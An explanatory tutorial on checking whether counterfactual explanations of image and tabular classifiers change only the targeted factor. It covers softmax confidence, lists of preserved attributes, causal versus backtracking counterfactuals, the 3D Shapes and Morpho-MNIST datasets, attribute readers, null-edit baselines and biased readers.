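# Checking that a counterfactual explanation changes only the targeted factor: preserved attributes and softmax confidence

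## What a counterfactual explanation claims

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture was assigned to a particular class. One way to find out is to use a counterfactual explanation, which is an edited version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class (the target class). A person compares the two versions to see what made the difference.

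Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of objects in a plain room by the object's colour, which can be red, orange, blue or green. An editing program takes a picture of a red cylinder and produces a second picture that the classifier should classify as green. If only the cylinder's colour has changed, the pair looks like good evidence that the classifier relies on the object's colour. If the cylinder has also shrunk, or if the classifier only narrowly favours green, the pair is much weaker evidence. The example comes from *Born Identity Network* (Oh, Yoon and Suk, 2020), which trained a network to make such edits.

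### Logits and softmax

A neural-network classifier with $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ numbers, one for each class. These are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and a larger one counts in favour of its class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that behave like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

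Here are invented logits for the red cylinder and for its edited version, with the softmax outputs that follow from them.

| Class | Logit, original | Softmax, original | Logit, edited | Softmax, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6.0 | 0.973 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| Orange | 2.0 | 0.018 | 0.0 | 0.006 |
| Blue | 0.0 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Green | 1.0 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 0.930 |

The predicted class is the one with the largest output, and *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) defines the classifier's confidence as the value of that output. The target probability is the output for the target class, whether or not it is the largest. In the table, the target class is green, so the target probability rises from 0.007 to 0.930.

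Softmax outputs sum to one whatever the input, because the formula divides every term by the total. The colour classifier's four outputs sum to one even for a photograph of a dog or television static, and none of them stands for "none of these". Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the outputs, because the constant cancels, so the outputs depend only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 6, 2, 0 and 1 give the same outputs as logits of −4, −8, −10 and −9.

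So an output of 0.93 for green means that green scored far higher than the other three classes, not that the picture has a 93% chance of showing a green object. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) notes that the outputs are often too high for the predicted class. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects several published warnings against reading them as the model's confidence, especially on inputs unlike the training data. An edited picture may well be unlike that data.

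### The definition and its origin

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularized the term "counterfactual explanation" in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, an article on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They wanted something a company could give to a person affected by an automated decision without disclosing or explaining how the model works. In their example, a person refused a loan is told that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. In their general form, the score was $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been $p'$ if those values had been different and "all other variables had remained constant".

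Wachter and colleagues took the "closest possible world" from the philosophy of counterfactual statements, where the main reference is David Lewis. They name the work of David Martens and Foster Provost as their nearest predecessor in machine learning. Martens and Provost looked for words to delete from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, also credit a 2015 paper by Cui and co-authors, which searched for the lowest-cost change that moves an input into a desired class.

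To find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$, Wachter and colleagues keep the model $f$ fixed and solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the output they want and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. The squared term pulls the output towards $y'$, and $d$ pulls the edited input back towards the original. In practice they solve for $x'$ repeatedly with a larger and larger weight $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough to $y'$.

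Later work on images usually adds a demand for realism. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the usual form for two classes. With more than two classes and a target class $t$ it becomes

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k p_k(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$, the "data manifold", is the set of inputs that look like real data.

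Each part of this formula rules out a useless answer. Without the distance, the editor could discard the red cylinder and return a picture of a green ball in another room. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) copies regions from an image of the target class into the original. Copying the whole image would always work, so the method searches for the smallest number of regions that changes the predicted class. Without the realism condition, the search can return an adversarial example, an input altered so that the classifier's answer changes but nothing meaningful to a person does. Wachter and colleagues also saw this risk, and wrote that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the starting point.

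The choice of distance can determine what the explanation is. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. With plain squared distance, the grade average changed from 3.7 to 3.5, the exam score from 48.0 to 47.9, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, from 0 to a meaningless 0.9. They then restricted race to 0 or 1 and measured distance by absolute differences, each divided by the typical spread of its variable. For the same student and network, only the exam score now changed, from 48.0 to 32.4.

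### Target class and targeted factor

The colour example is too simple to show the difference between the target class and the targeted factor. The target class is the class that the classifier should assign to the edited picture. The targeted factor is the property of the picture that the edit is meant to change. When the target class is "green object", choosing the class also specifies the factor, because the object's hue defines the class.

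Oh and colleagues edited brain scans to change a classifier's label between "normal", "mild cognitive impairment" and "Alzheimer's disease". A disease class like "Alzheimer's disease" does not correspond to a single property of a scan. An edit might enlarge the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces of the brain), thin the cortex or shrink the hippocampus, and the class name does not specify which of these should change.

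Hair colour causes the same trouble, although it seems closer to the cylinder. Bender and colleagues illustrate a classifier that changes its prediction for a face from "blond" to "non-blond" when an edit either darkens the hair or adds a beard. If the targeted factor is hair colour, the beard is an off-target change, a change in something that the edit should have left alone. But if the question is what the classifier uses, the beard may be the more valuable finding, since it suggests a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Whoever checks the edited face therefore has to specify the targeted factor before looking at the result.

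Some evaluations measure the targeted factor separately from an attribute that should stay the same. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures blondness and maleness in each edited face, and tumour probability and staining intensity in each edited tissue slide. The second measurement in each pair can reveal an unintended change, such as when an edit aimed at hair also changes the apparent sex of the face.

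### Three claims and two checks

Someone who shows the red cylinder beside its green version and says "this is why the classifier answered red" is making three claims at once:

1. The edit changed the prediction. The classifier answered red before and answers green now.
2. The edit changed only one thing. The cylinder has a new hue, and its scale, its shape and the room are as they were.
3. The changed thing is what the classifier relies on. It answered red because of the object's hue.

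People often run these together, partly because a good picture makes all of them feel obvious at a glance.

The softmax-confidence check tests the claim that the prediction changed. It runs the edited picture through the explained classifier and reads the probability of the target class. The predicted class alone is a weak test. With four classes, green can be the predicted class at a probability of 0.27 if the other three share the rest about equally, and this counts as a change of class just as 0.93 does. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which explains a classifier of privacy in images, therefore counts an edit as a counterfactual if the prediction changes, and separately measures how strongly the classifier supports the new class.

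The preserved-attributes check tests the claim that only one thing changed by comparing the untargeted attributes, such as scale and shape, before and after the edit. A softmax score cannot replace this comparison, because a cylinder that turned green and shrank by half may get the same 0.93 as one that only turned green. In an example from Němeček and colleagues, several methods each produced a counterfactual for the same refused applicant in a German credit dataset. Their own method changed one feature, a rival changed three, and all the others changed at least five, which leaves the applicant unable to tell which changes mattered.

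A small total distance also does not guarantee that only one attribute changed. Bender and colleagues describe a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that moves it across the border might be a faint scatter of unrelated pixel changes, but a clear change to the mouth alone is more informative to the viewer.

Neither check directly tests whether the classifier relies on the targeted factor. Suppose the colour classifier responds to the amount of green anywhere in the picture. Repainting the cylinder green adds enough green to change the answer, and the target probability is high. The scale, shape and room are unchanged, so both checks pass. Yet the same classifier might answer "green" for a red cylinder in a green room. The pair of pictures shows only that, for this picture and these two hues, changing the object's hue changes the answer.

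Wachter and colleagues argue that, under the kinds of distance they use, if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision about that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether race mattered. The counterfactuals for their law-school network changed the race of black students but not of white students, although the same network had scored both groups. Someone who saw only the white students' explanations could easily have concluded that race played no part.

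People want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the classifier's decision depends on. Assessing this requires both checks, because there is no effect to explain unless the prediction changed, and we can't tell which attribute changed the prediction if several attributes changed at once.

### The 3D Shapes dataset

To check whether an edit kept the scale of an object, one has to know the scale. For photographs somebody has to estimate it. Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018) avoids the problem, because a program generated every image from known settings. Each image shows one object in a room, in colour, at 64 by 64 pixels. Six factors determine it:

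| Factor | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Floor hue | 10 |
| Wall hue | 10 |
| Object hue | 10 |
| Scale | 8 |
| Shape | 4 |
| Orientation | 15 |

Every combination of the six factor values occurs exactly once, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images. The file stores each image's factor values with it. Orientation runs from −30 to 30. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019), which used the same images, describes orientation as the camera angle, so changing it shifts the view of the whole room. Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih originally used the dataset to assess whether methods that learn without labels could separate the factors.

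The 3D Shapes dataset has a great advantage for checking counterfactual explanations because it contains the correct result as an image. For any red cylinder, it has exactly nine other images that differ only in object hue, whereas no collection of photographs has such a set for a blond man with a beard. The *3D Shapes Dataset* demo notebook includes a function that computes an image's position in the file from its factor values, which lets an evaluator look these images up. One step in object hue moves the position by 8 × 4 × 15 = 480 rows, so the same cylinder three hues along is 1,440 rows away. The evaluator can then compare the edited image with the matching dataset image and see every difference.

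The full grid also removes the correlations that make real data hard to interpret. Across the 480,000 images, green and red objects have the same average size and appear in front of green walls equally often. A classifier trained on a random sample of them gains almost nothing by using scale to predict object hue, and one that looked for green anywhere in the image would often be wrong, because the walls and floors vary in hue too. Researchers can deliberately create a shortcut in the data, for instance by removing all the small green objects, and then test whether an explanation reveals it.

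This tidiness also limits what we can conclude from a good result on rendered rooms. Hue and scale vary independently in those images, but in photographs of people, hair colour, sex and age tend to occur in particular combinations. An editing program that learned from such photographs may change these attributes together.

The stored values also describe only the 480,000 original images. A newly edited image has no entry in the file, so its scale and shape must be measured with an attribute reader, which is a program or trained model that outputs an attribute's value for a given input. The attribute reader's measurements can also be wrong.

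## Deciding which attributes must stay the same

To check that an edit changed only the targeted factor, evaluators first need to list the attributes that must stay the same. They should write this list before looking at any edited input, because afterwards it is easy to excuse unintended changes. For example, if an edit that makes a face smile also removes its glasses, someone could argue that smiling people wear glasses less often.

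For the red cylinder the list takes a minute. The targeted factor is object hue, and none of the other five factors in the 3D Shapes dataset depends on it, so all five must stay the same. Most data is less convenient, and the list has to put each attribute into one of three groups:

- Must not move: any change in the attribute is an off-target change.
- May move: the attribute depends on the targeted factor, so some change in it is acceptable. The list should also give the expected direction and rough size, since a reason for income to fall a little is no excuse for an income of zero.
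- Unknown: nobody has good evidence either way.

### Holding fixed or letting follow

Suppose a row in a table describes an engineer, and an edit changes the occupation to nurse. Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, argue that average work hours and income would probably have to change too. Otherwise the row describes a nurse with an engineer's hours and pay, which they call an unnatural instance. Keeping the other attributes fixed can even make a row contradict itself. For example, in census data that records family relationships, changing only a person's sex can produce a female "husband".

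If a counterfactual changes a loan applicant's occupation to nurse and holds everything else fixed, any change in the classifier's output must come from the occupation. But the classifier may have seen few or no nurses with the applicant's other attributes in training, and its output for an input unlike its training data may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary applicants.

Lists of criteria for a good counterfactual explanation often include both respect for causal relations and sparsity, meaning that few features change. Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)*, include both and recommend changing only one to three features. The edit from engineer to nurse already changes three if hours and income change with the occupation.

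Dahal and Kacker choose between the two positions by measuring how strongly the edited attribute $A$ is associated with each other attribute $B$. Their measure is mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between two attributes is zero when they are independent. With natural logarithms, it can reach at most 0.69 when one of them has only two values. If no other attribute has mutual information above 0.1 with the edited attribute, the method changes only the edited attribute. Otherwise, a trained network also adjusts the related attributes. In one census dataset, the mutual information between sex and family relationship was 0.27, so the network adjusted the related attributes. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, neither sex nor race had mutual information above 0.05 with any other attribute.

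Mutual information is a reasonable way to screen a long list of attributes, but it isn't enough to decide which ones must stay the same. A low score doesn't guarantee that changing an attribute will give a natural result. On German credit data, sex and age scored no higher than 0.04 with any other attribute, so Dahal and Kacker changed them directly. Only 45% of the rows edited for sex and 43% of those edited for age then satisfied the rules they had mined from the data, possibly because a rule can involve several attributes while the score covers only two at a time. A high score is also ambiguous, because it doesn't distinguish which attribute causes the other or whether a third factor causes both.

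### Propagating, partial and backtracking counterfactuals

A causal graph records the missing direction. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the direct causes of a variable are its parents. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its parents and from a background term that stands for everything outside the diagram. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use a small example:

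$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z$$

Here $X$ causes $Y$, and both cause $Z$. Suppose we observe $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. The background terms must then have been $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. We ask what would have happened if $Y$ had been 3.

The standard answer, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to intervene on $Y$. We keep the background terms and replace the equation for $Y$ with $Y = 3$. Nothing upstream of $Y$ changes, so $X$ is still 1, while the effect on $Z$ downstream is to make it $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$.

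A partial intervention changes one parent and holds the others fixed. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, define it for images, whose parents are attributes such as hue and scale. For example, if an image had attributes $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, a partial intervention might set $Y = 3$ while holding $X = 1$ and $Z = 2$. Monteiro and colleagues point out that this is still an intervention on every parent. In the example, $Z$ would otherwise have risen to 3, so keeping it at 2 requires intervening on it too.

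Backtracking counterfactuals keep all the equations and change the background terms instead. If $X + U_Y$ has to equal 3, then $X$, $U_Y$ or both must have been different from the start, and there are infinitely many ways to divide the change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among them with a measure of closeness to the actual world. In their example, the most likely value of $X$ is

$$1 + \frac{r}{1+r}$$

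where $r$ is large if $U_X$ changes more easily than $U_Y$, and small if it changes less easily. When the two change equally easily, $r = 1$ and $X$ becomes 1.5.

| Reading | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial intervention | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Intervention that propagates | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, $r = 1$ | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Backtracking, almost all through $X$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |

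Which attributes must stay the same depends on the reading. If $Y$ is the targeted factor, a partial intervention requires both $X$ and $Z$ to stay the same. A propagating intervention keeps $X$ the same but lets $Z$ change, and backtracking lets both change.

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, illustrate the difference between intervention and backtracking with images of handwritten digits in which stroke thickness affects intensity. When they made a digit more intense by intervention, its thickness stayed the same, producing an intense but unusually thin digit of a kind that the dataset hardly contains. Backtracking also made the digit thicker, and it looked like the others in the dataset. When they edited thickness, which has no causes in the graph, both methods gave the same result. They also trained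 a model with the arrow reversed, so that intensity caused thickness. The results of a thickness edit then depended on the chosen measure of closeness, even though the choice of measure should have made no difference.

### Where the graph comes from

The choice of which attributes must stay the same is only as good as the arrows in the causal graph, and for photographs those arrows are usually assumptions. *CausalGAN* (2017), an early image generator that used a causal graph of face attributes, is typical. It assumes that smiling causes a slightly open mouth and narrowed eyes. Under that graph, a smile edit may open the mouth, but a mouth edit must not add a smile, so opening people's mouths should leave the proportion who smile at 0.48. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) tested mouth edits. All the methods it compared opened the mouth, but one baseline also changed the smile.

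Arrows like this one are plausible, but the data doesn't always fit the whole graph. *CausalVAE* (2020) used a graph of gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) ran statistical tests on the same four attributes and found relations inconsistent with the graph originally proposed for them. For example, gender and mouth opening were still associated after the test accounted for smiling ($p = 7 \times 10^{-6}$). In a large dataset, even a weak association can produce a tiny $p$-value, and the $p$-value doesn't identify the cause, which might be how photographers pose men and women. Without better evidence, when either attribute is the targeted factor, the other belongs in the unknown group.

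Some editing programs also need a list that separates the attributes an edit should change from those it should preserve. Many programs strengthen an edit by increasing a single weight on the whole description of the desired picture. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that this also exaggerates attributes that should stay the same. Their method gives each group of attributes its own weight, but it takes the graph or grouping as given. The person checking the edits should write their own list, because a check that uses the same grouping will miss any mistake in it.

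### Which reading suits which question

A loan example from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows why no single reading suits every purpose. A bank grants a loan when the applicant's salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, which is $25,000 short.

With the balance frozen, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance, so the score rises by $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$. A raise of $10,000 is then enough, compared with $25,000 when the balance is frozen.

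The propagating intervention is the right reading for someone advising the applicant, because the applicant's savings will change with their salary. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a frozen counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the expected result only if the changed variables don't affect other variables. Freezing can therefore make advice fail. For example, a rice grower who moves to higher ground for a better yield also gets colder air, so the yield may not improve.

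An auditor who wants to know how sensitive the classifier is to salary should hold the balance fixed. The formula then gives one point per dollar of salary. If the auditor lets the balance change with salary, the result is 2.5 points per dollar, of which 1.5 come from the balance. Wachter and colleagues built the first approach into their definition. It requires no causal graph, but it does require inputs that the classifier can reasonably handle. If holding an attribute fixed would produce an impossible input, the auditor should let it change and report that.

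Backtracking suits diagnostic questions about what else would probably have been different if one thing had been different. If we learned that the applicant's balance was really $30,000, we might suspect that their salary was higher too. That inference is sensible but useless as advice, since depositing $5,000 doesn't raise anyone's salary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also recommend backtracking for people who want to understand or contest a decision, partly because the results stay close to real data. For checking whether a classifier uses one particular factor, though, backtracking has the same drawback as any reading that changes several attributes together.

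Either causal reading can be right when the goal is to simulate the world. If something outside the model sets the factor, as when a photographer asks a person to smile, the factor's effects should change accordingly and its causes should stay the same. If we only suppose that the factor had been different, we should backtrack, changing its causes to ones that would explain the difference.

### A finished list for a smile edit

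When an edit adds a smile to a photograph of an unsmiling face, the attributes that must stay the same depend on the purpose of the edit. Someone who wants to see what the face would look like smiling needs a different list of preserved attributes from someone auditing a "smiling" classifier, who wants to know whether it responds to the smile itself or only to an open mouth. The audit should preserve every attribute that a real face could keep unchanged while smiling.

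| Attribute | Simulating the smile | Auditing the classifier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth opening | May move (open) | Must not move | Smiling often opens the mouth, but people also smile with closed lips |
| Cheek shape | May move (rise) | May move (rise) | Raised cheeks are part of most smiles |
| Narrowed eyes | May move (narrow) | Must not move | Smiling can narrow the eyes, but a slight smile need not |
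| Head tilt | Unknown | Must not move | People may tilt their heads when they smile, but they don't have to |
| Age | Must not move | Must not move | Smiling doesn't make anyone older |
| Hair | Must not move | Must not move | Smiling doesn't affect it |
| Glasses | Must not move | Must not move | Smiling doesn't affect them |
| Background | Must not move | Must not move | It isn't part of the person |

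The rows for hair and glasses are useful, though they may seem obvious, because a smile edit can change either one by accident. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) treated an open mouth as an effect of smiling, and its smile edits changed both together. In preliminary experiments, the edits sometimes also caused hair loss or removed glasses, because of accidental correlations in the photographs. The remedy was to give the model extra labels for sex, lipstick, baldness and hats, and leave those labels unchanged during the edit.

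A smile creases the skin around the eyes, and an attribute reader that estimates age from creases may give too high an age. The list should therefore name the creases separately, as something that may change, so that nobody mistakes them for a change in age.

Head tilt is the only attribute for which it is unclear whether it must stay the same. If the editing program allows it, the simplest approach is to make the edit twice, once with the head held still and once with it free to tilt, and report both. If the classifier gives both edited faces nearly the same target probability, holding the head still makes little difference to its output for this face.

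## Measuring off-target change when every attribute is labelled

After listing the preserved attributes, the evaluator can measure whether an edit changed them. This is easiest on datasets that label every attribute, such as 3D Shapes, because the evaluator knows each attribute's value before the edit and the value it should have afterwards. For a few datasets, the evaluator can also obtain the exact image that a perfect edit would produce.

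### Comparing the edit with the true image

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, wanted to explain why a classifier had mislabelled a particular room. They found existing image editors inadequate for making the counterfactual images, so they looked the images up in the full grid of the 3D Shapes dataset. For each factor in turn, they drew 100 samples for each possible value and averaged the classifier's outputs. Only changing the floor hue moved the average to the correct class.

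The same look-up can score an editing program that has turned a red cylinder green. The evaluator retrieves the matching dataset image and averages the absolute differences between the two images' pixel values:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x'_i - x^{\text{true}}_i\right|$$

Here $x'$ is the edited image, $x^{\text{true}}$ is the retrieved one, and $N$ is the number of pixel values in each. $E$ is zero only if the two images match exactly, which is a far stricter test than judging by eye whether the scale and shape look the same.

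Pixel differences from the original image would not isolate off-target change, because a correct recolouring also changes every pixel of the cylinder. Parafita and Vitrià raise the same problem with training an image editor to stay close to its input. If the two images being compared both show a green cylinder, the requested change does not add to the difference between them, so any difference that remains is an error.

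A shrunken cylinder, an incomplete hue change and a general blur can all raise $E$. To tell them apart, the evaluator can compare the edited image with the 32 dataset images that combine the intended hues and orientation with each of the 8 scales and 4 shapes. If the closest match is a cylinder two scale steps smaller than the original, the edit probably shrank the object.

The right image to look up depends on which attributes the evaluator holds fixed. In one of Parafita and Vitrià's illustrations, changing an object's shape also makes it larger. An evaluator simulating that effect should look up the new shape at the larger scale, while one who holds scale fixed should look it up at the original scale.

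True images are also available for Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose strokes a program can make thicker or brighter by a chosen amount. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, used it to compare several editing programs. When changing thickness, an earlier program called MED had an average thickness error of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for a simplified version of their own program. MED was also slightly better at keeping the intensity right. But its squared pixel error against the true images was 0.0220, more than three times the other program's 0.0067. Judged on the two attributes alone, MED would have ranked higher even though its images were further from the true ones. Wu and colleagues were testing their own program against a rival, so this is not an independent ranking, but it does show that measuring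 two attributes can miss a large difference in image accuracy.

### Attribute readers

Most labelled datasets have no true image to look up, so the evaluator needs an attribute reader for each preserved attribute.

Some attribute readers are ordinary programs that follow a fixed procedure. The one for Morpho-MNIST converts a digit to pure black and white and reduces its strokes to a thin skeleton. It measures stroke length as the length of the skeleton, and thickness as the average distance from the skeleton to the nearest edge. It also measures the digit's slant and the width, height and area of a box around it.

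*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used these measurements to compare methods for turning one digit into another, such as a 9 into a 7. Its method changed the thickness by 8% on average, compared with 17% for a method that searches for the edit by optimization. The average relative change in slant was 250% for its method and 440% for the other.

The slant figures look much worse than they probably are, because Cao and colleagues divide each change by the original value, and the slant of an upright digit is close to zero. A change from 1 degree to 4 degrees is a relative change of 300%, while the same 3-degree change from 20 to 23 is 15%. The plain difference in degrees is a better measure for slant.

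The six measurements also fall into different groups on the evaluator's list. Thickness and slant depend on handwriting, so they should stay the same when the digit changes. Length and width may have to change, since an 8 needs more stroke than a 1.

Cao and colleagues also measured change from a reconstruction of the original image rather than from the original. Their method compresses the image into a short code, edits the code and turns it back into an image, which loses some detail even without an edit. Comparing against the reconstruction isolates the effect of the edit from this loss. But people who receive the explanation will normally compare the edited image with the original, so an evaluator should report the loss as well.

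No simple rule can recognize a smile, so evaluators usually train a network on labelled photographs to do it. They also train networks to predict scale and shape in newly edited 3D Shapes images. These networks make mistakes, and comparing an original image with its edited version requires two predictions, either of which can be wrong. If a network misclassifies 2% of images at random, its predictions will differ in about 4% of pairs in which the attribute did not change.

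### Null edits as a baseline

A null edit shows how much apparent change comes from the reader's mistakes and from the general distortion that the editing program adds. For the red cylinder, the target colour is green in the real edit and red in the null edit. Both images go through the same editing program and reader, but the null edit should leave the image unchanged.

Let $R_j(x)$ be the reader's value for attribute $j$ in image $x$. Over $n$ real edits, the share of images in which the reader reports a change is

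$$T_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[R_j(x'_i) \neq R_j(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two readings differ and 0 if they agree. If $N_j$ is the same share for null edits, the off-target change that the real edits add is

$$D_j = T_j - N_j$$

For an attribute measured on a continuous scale, such as slant, the average size of the change replaces the share. The whole procedure is then:

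1. Choose labelled images that neither the editing program nor the attribute readers saw in training.
2. Test each reader on unedited images, including rare combinations of attributes.
3. Make real edits and null edits with the same settings.
4. Read every preserved attribute before and after each edit.
5. Compute $D_j$ for each attribute, and compare it with a tolerance chosen in advance.

Off-target change should be reported separately for each attribute, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. If an edit changes the scale in 20% of images and leaves four other attributes alone, the average over the five is only 4%.

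The evaluator should report $N_j$ beside $D_j$. If the reader detects a change in scale after 30% of null edits and 31% of real ones, the difference is only one point, but either the editing program or the reader is too unreliable to support any conclusion about scale.

Null edits can also be too easy a test. Wu and colleagues warn that a badly trained program could learn to discard what is particular to an image whenever the requested value differs from the original. Such a program might copy the image almost perfectly in a null edit but lose the object's shape when recolouring it. In that case $N_j$ is low and $T_j$ is high, so the per-attribute comparison reveals the fault, but a test using only null edits would miss it.

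### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Monteiro and colleagues included null edits in a set of three measurements. Each measures how far an editing program departs from a property that holds in every causal model in Judea Pearl's theory. In what follows, $f(x, a, a^*)$ is the program's output for an image $x$ with attribute values $a$ and requested values $a^*$.

**Composition** measures the damage done by a null edit:

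$$\text{composition}^{(m)} = d\left(x,\; f^{(m)}(x, a, a)\right)$$

The superscript $m$ means the program edits its own output $m$ times, and $d$ is the average difference in pixel intensity. A perfect program scores 0.

**Reversibility** measures the damage done by a round trip, for example from red to green and back to red:

$$\text{reversibility} = d\left(x,\; f\left(f(x, a, a^*),\, a^*,\, a\right)\right)$$

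A perfect program also scores 0 here, as long as the edit loses no information. Sunglasses, for example, hide the eyes, so a program that adds them and then removes them can't reliably restore what was underneath. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that for most real data it is hard to know whether an edit is reversible.

**Effectiveness** measures whether an attribute reader finds the requested value:

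$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\left(R_k\left(f(x, a, a^*)\right),\; a^*_k\right)$$

$d_k$ is the reader's accuracy for categorical attributes such as shape, where higher is better, and the size of its error for continuous attributes, where lower is better. Monteiro and colleagues change one attribute at a time and hold the others fixed, so the requested value of each untargeted attribute is its original value. The reader's error on that attribute therefore measures off-target change.

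Composition and reversibility don't measure off-target change in a real edit. If a program shrinks the cylinder when painting it green and enlarges it when painting it red again, the round trip can be perfect even though the explanation shows the cylinder at the wrong size. The two pixel measurements add sensitivity to properties that nobody labelled, such as a person's handwriting.

### Coloured digits

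Monteiro and colleagues tried the measurements on handwritten digits that they had coloured. They expressed hue as a number from 0 to 1 and chose it at random in one version of the training data. In another version the hue depended on the digit, so threes had hues around 0.35 (green) and sevens around 0.75 (violet). They always tested on digits with random hues.

The comparison included two deliberately useless programs. One returned the original image regardless of the request, and the other drew a new digit with the requested value and hue without using the original. The useful program was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code and the requested attributes. The last two columns of the table give the measurements after edits that should have changed only the digit.

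| Program | Change after null edit | Change after round trip | Digit accuracy | Hue error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.50% | 1.38 |
| Ignores the original | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.08% | 1.32 |
| Autoencoder, trained on random hues | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.68% | 1.29 |
| Autoencoder, trained on hues tied to digits | 9.20 | 11.42 | 97.12% | 10.74 |

Doing nothing gives a perfect score on composition and reversibility, but it produces the requested digit only about a tenth of the time, when a randomly requested digit matches the existing one by chance. The program that ignores the original does well on both labelled attributes but replaces the handwriting with someone else's.

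The last row matters most for counterfactual explanations. When hue and digit were correlated in the training data, the autoencoder still produced the requested digit 97.12% of the time, but the average hue error rose from 1.29 to 10.74 points because it tended to change the hue along with the digit. An evaluator who checked only the digit would have noticed almost nothing wrong. The effect varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.77 points.

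Repeating the null edit exposed another weakness. After ten null edits, even the output of the autoencoder trained on random hues was 17.36 away from the original image, close to the 19.04 for the program whose output didn't depend on the original. The digit and hue could still be right, but little of the original handwriting remained. A single null edit is the better baseline for a single-edit explanation, while ten in a row show more clearly what kind of damage the program does.

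### Biased readers

Monteiro and colleagues could measure the hue error in the coloured digits reliably because they trained their attribute readers on digits with random hues. An evaluator who has only the original data would have to train them on data with the same correlations that caused the editing program's errors.

A digit classifier trained mostly on green threes and violet sevens may learn to use colour as well as shape. If a program correctly changes a green 3 into a green 7, the classifier may still predict 3. If another program wrongly turns the digit violet as well, the classifier will confidently predict 7. Scoring the edits by the classifier's confidence in 7 therefore favours the one with the off-target change.

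To measure the problem, Monteiro and colleagues trained models to predict digit and hue from images in which 99% of the digits had the hue associated with that digit and 1% had a random hue. On the test images, digit accuracy fell from 99.18% to 90.67%, and the average hue error rose from 1.38 to 6.34 points.

Their remedy was to resample the training data so that digit and hue became independent. In effect, an image with digit $d$ and hue $h$ gets the weight

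$$w(d,h) = \frac{P(d)\,P(h)}{P(d,h)}$$

With the hues divided into five bins, each bin holds about 20% of the images, and about 10% of the images are sevens. If hue and digit were independent, green sevens would make up 2% of the data. They make up only about 0.02%, so resampling has to draw each one about 100 times as often. With resampling, digit accuracy recovered to 96.70% and the hue error fell to 4.11 points. The recovery may have stopped there because the reader was trained repeatedly on the same few rare images.

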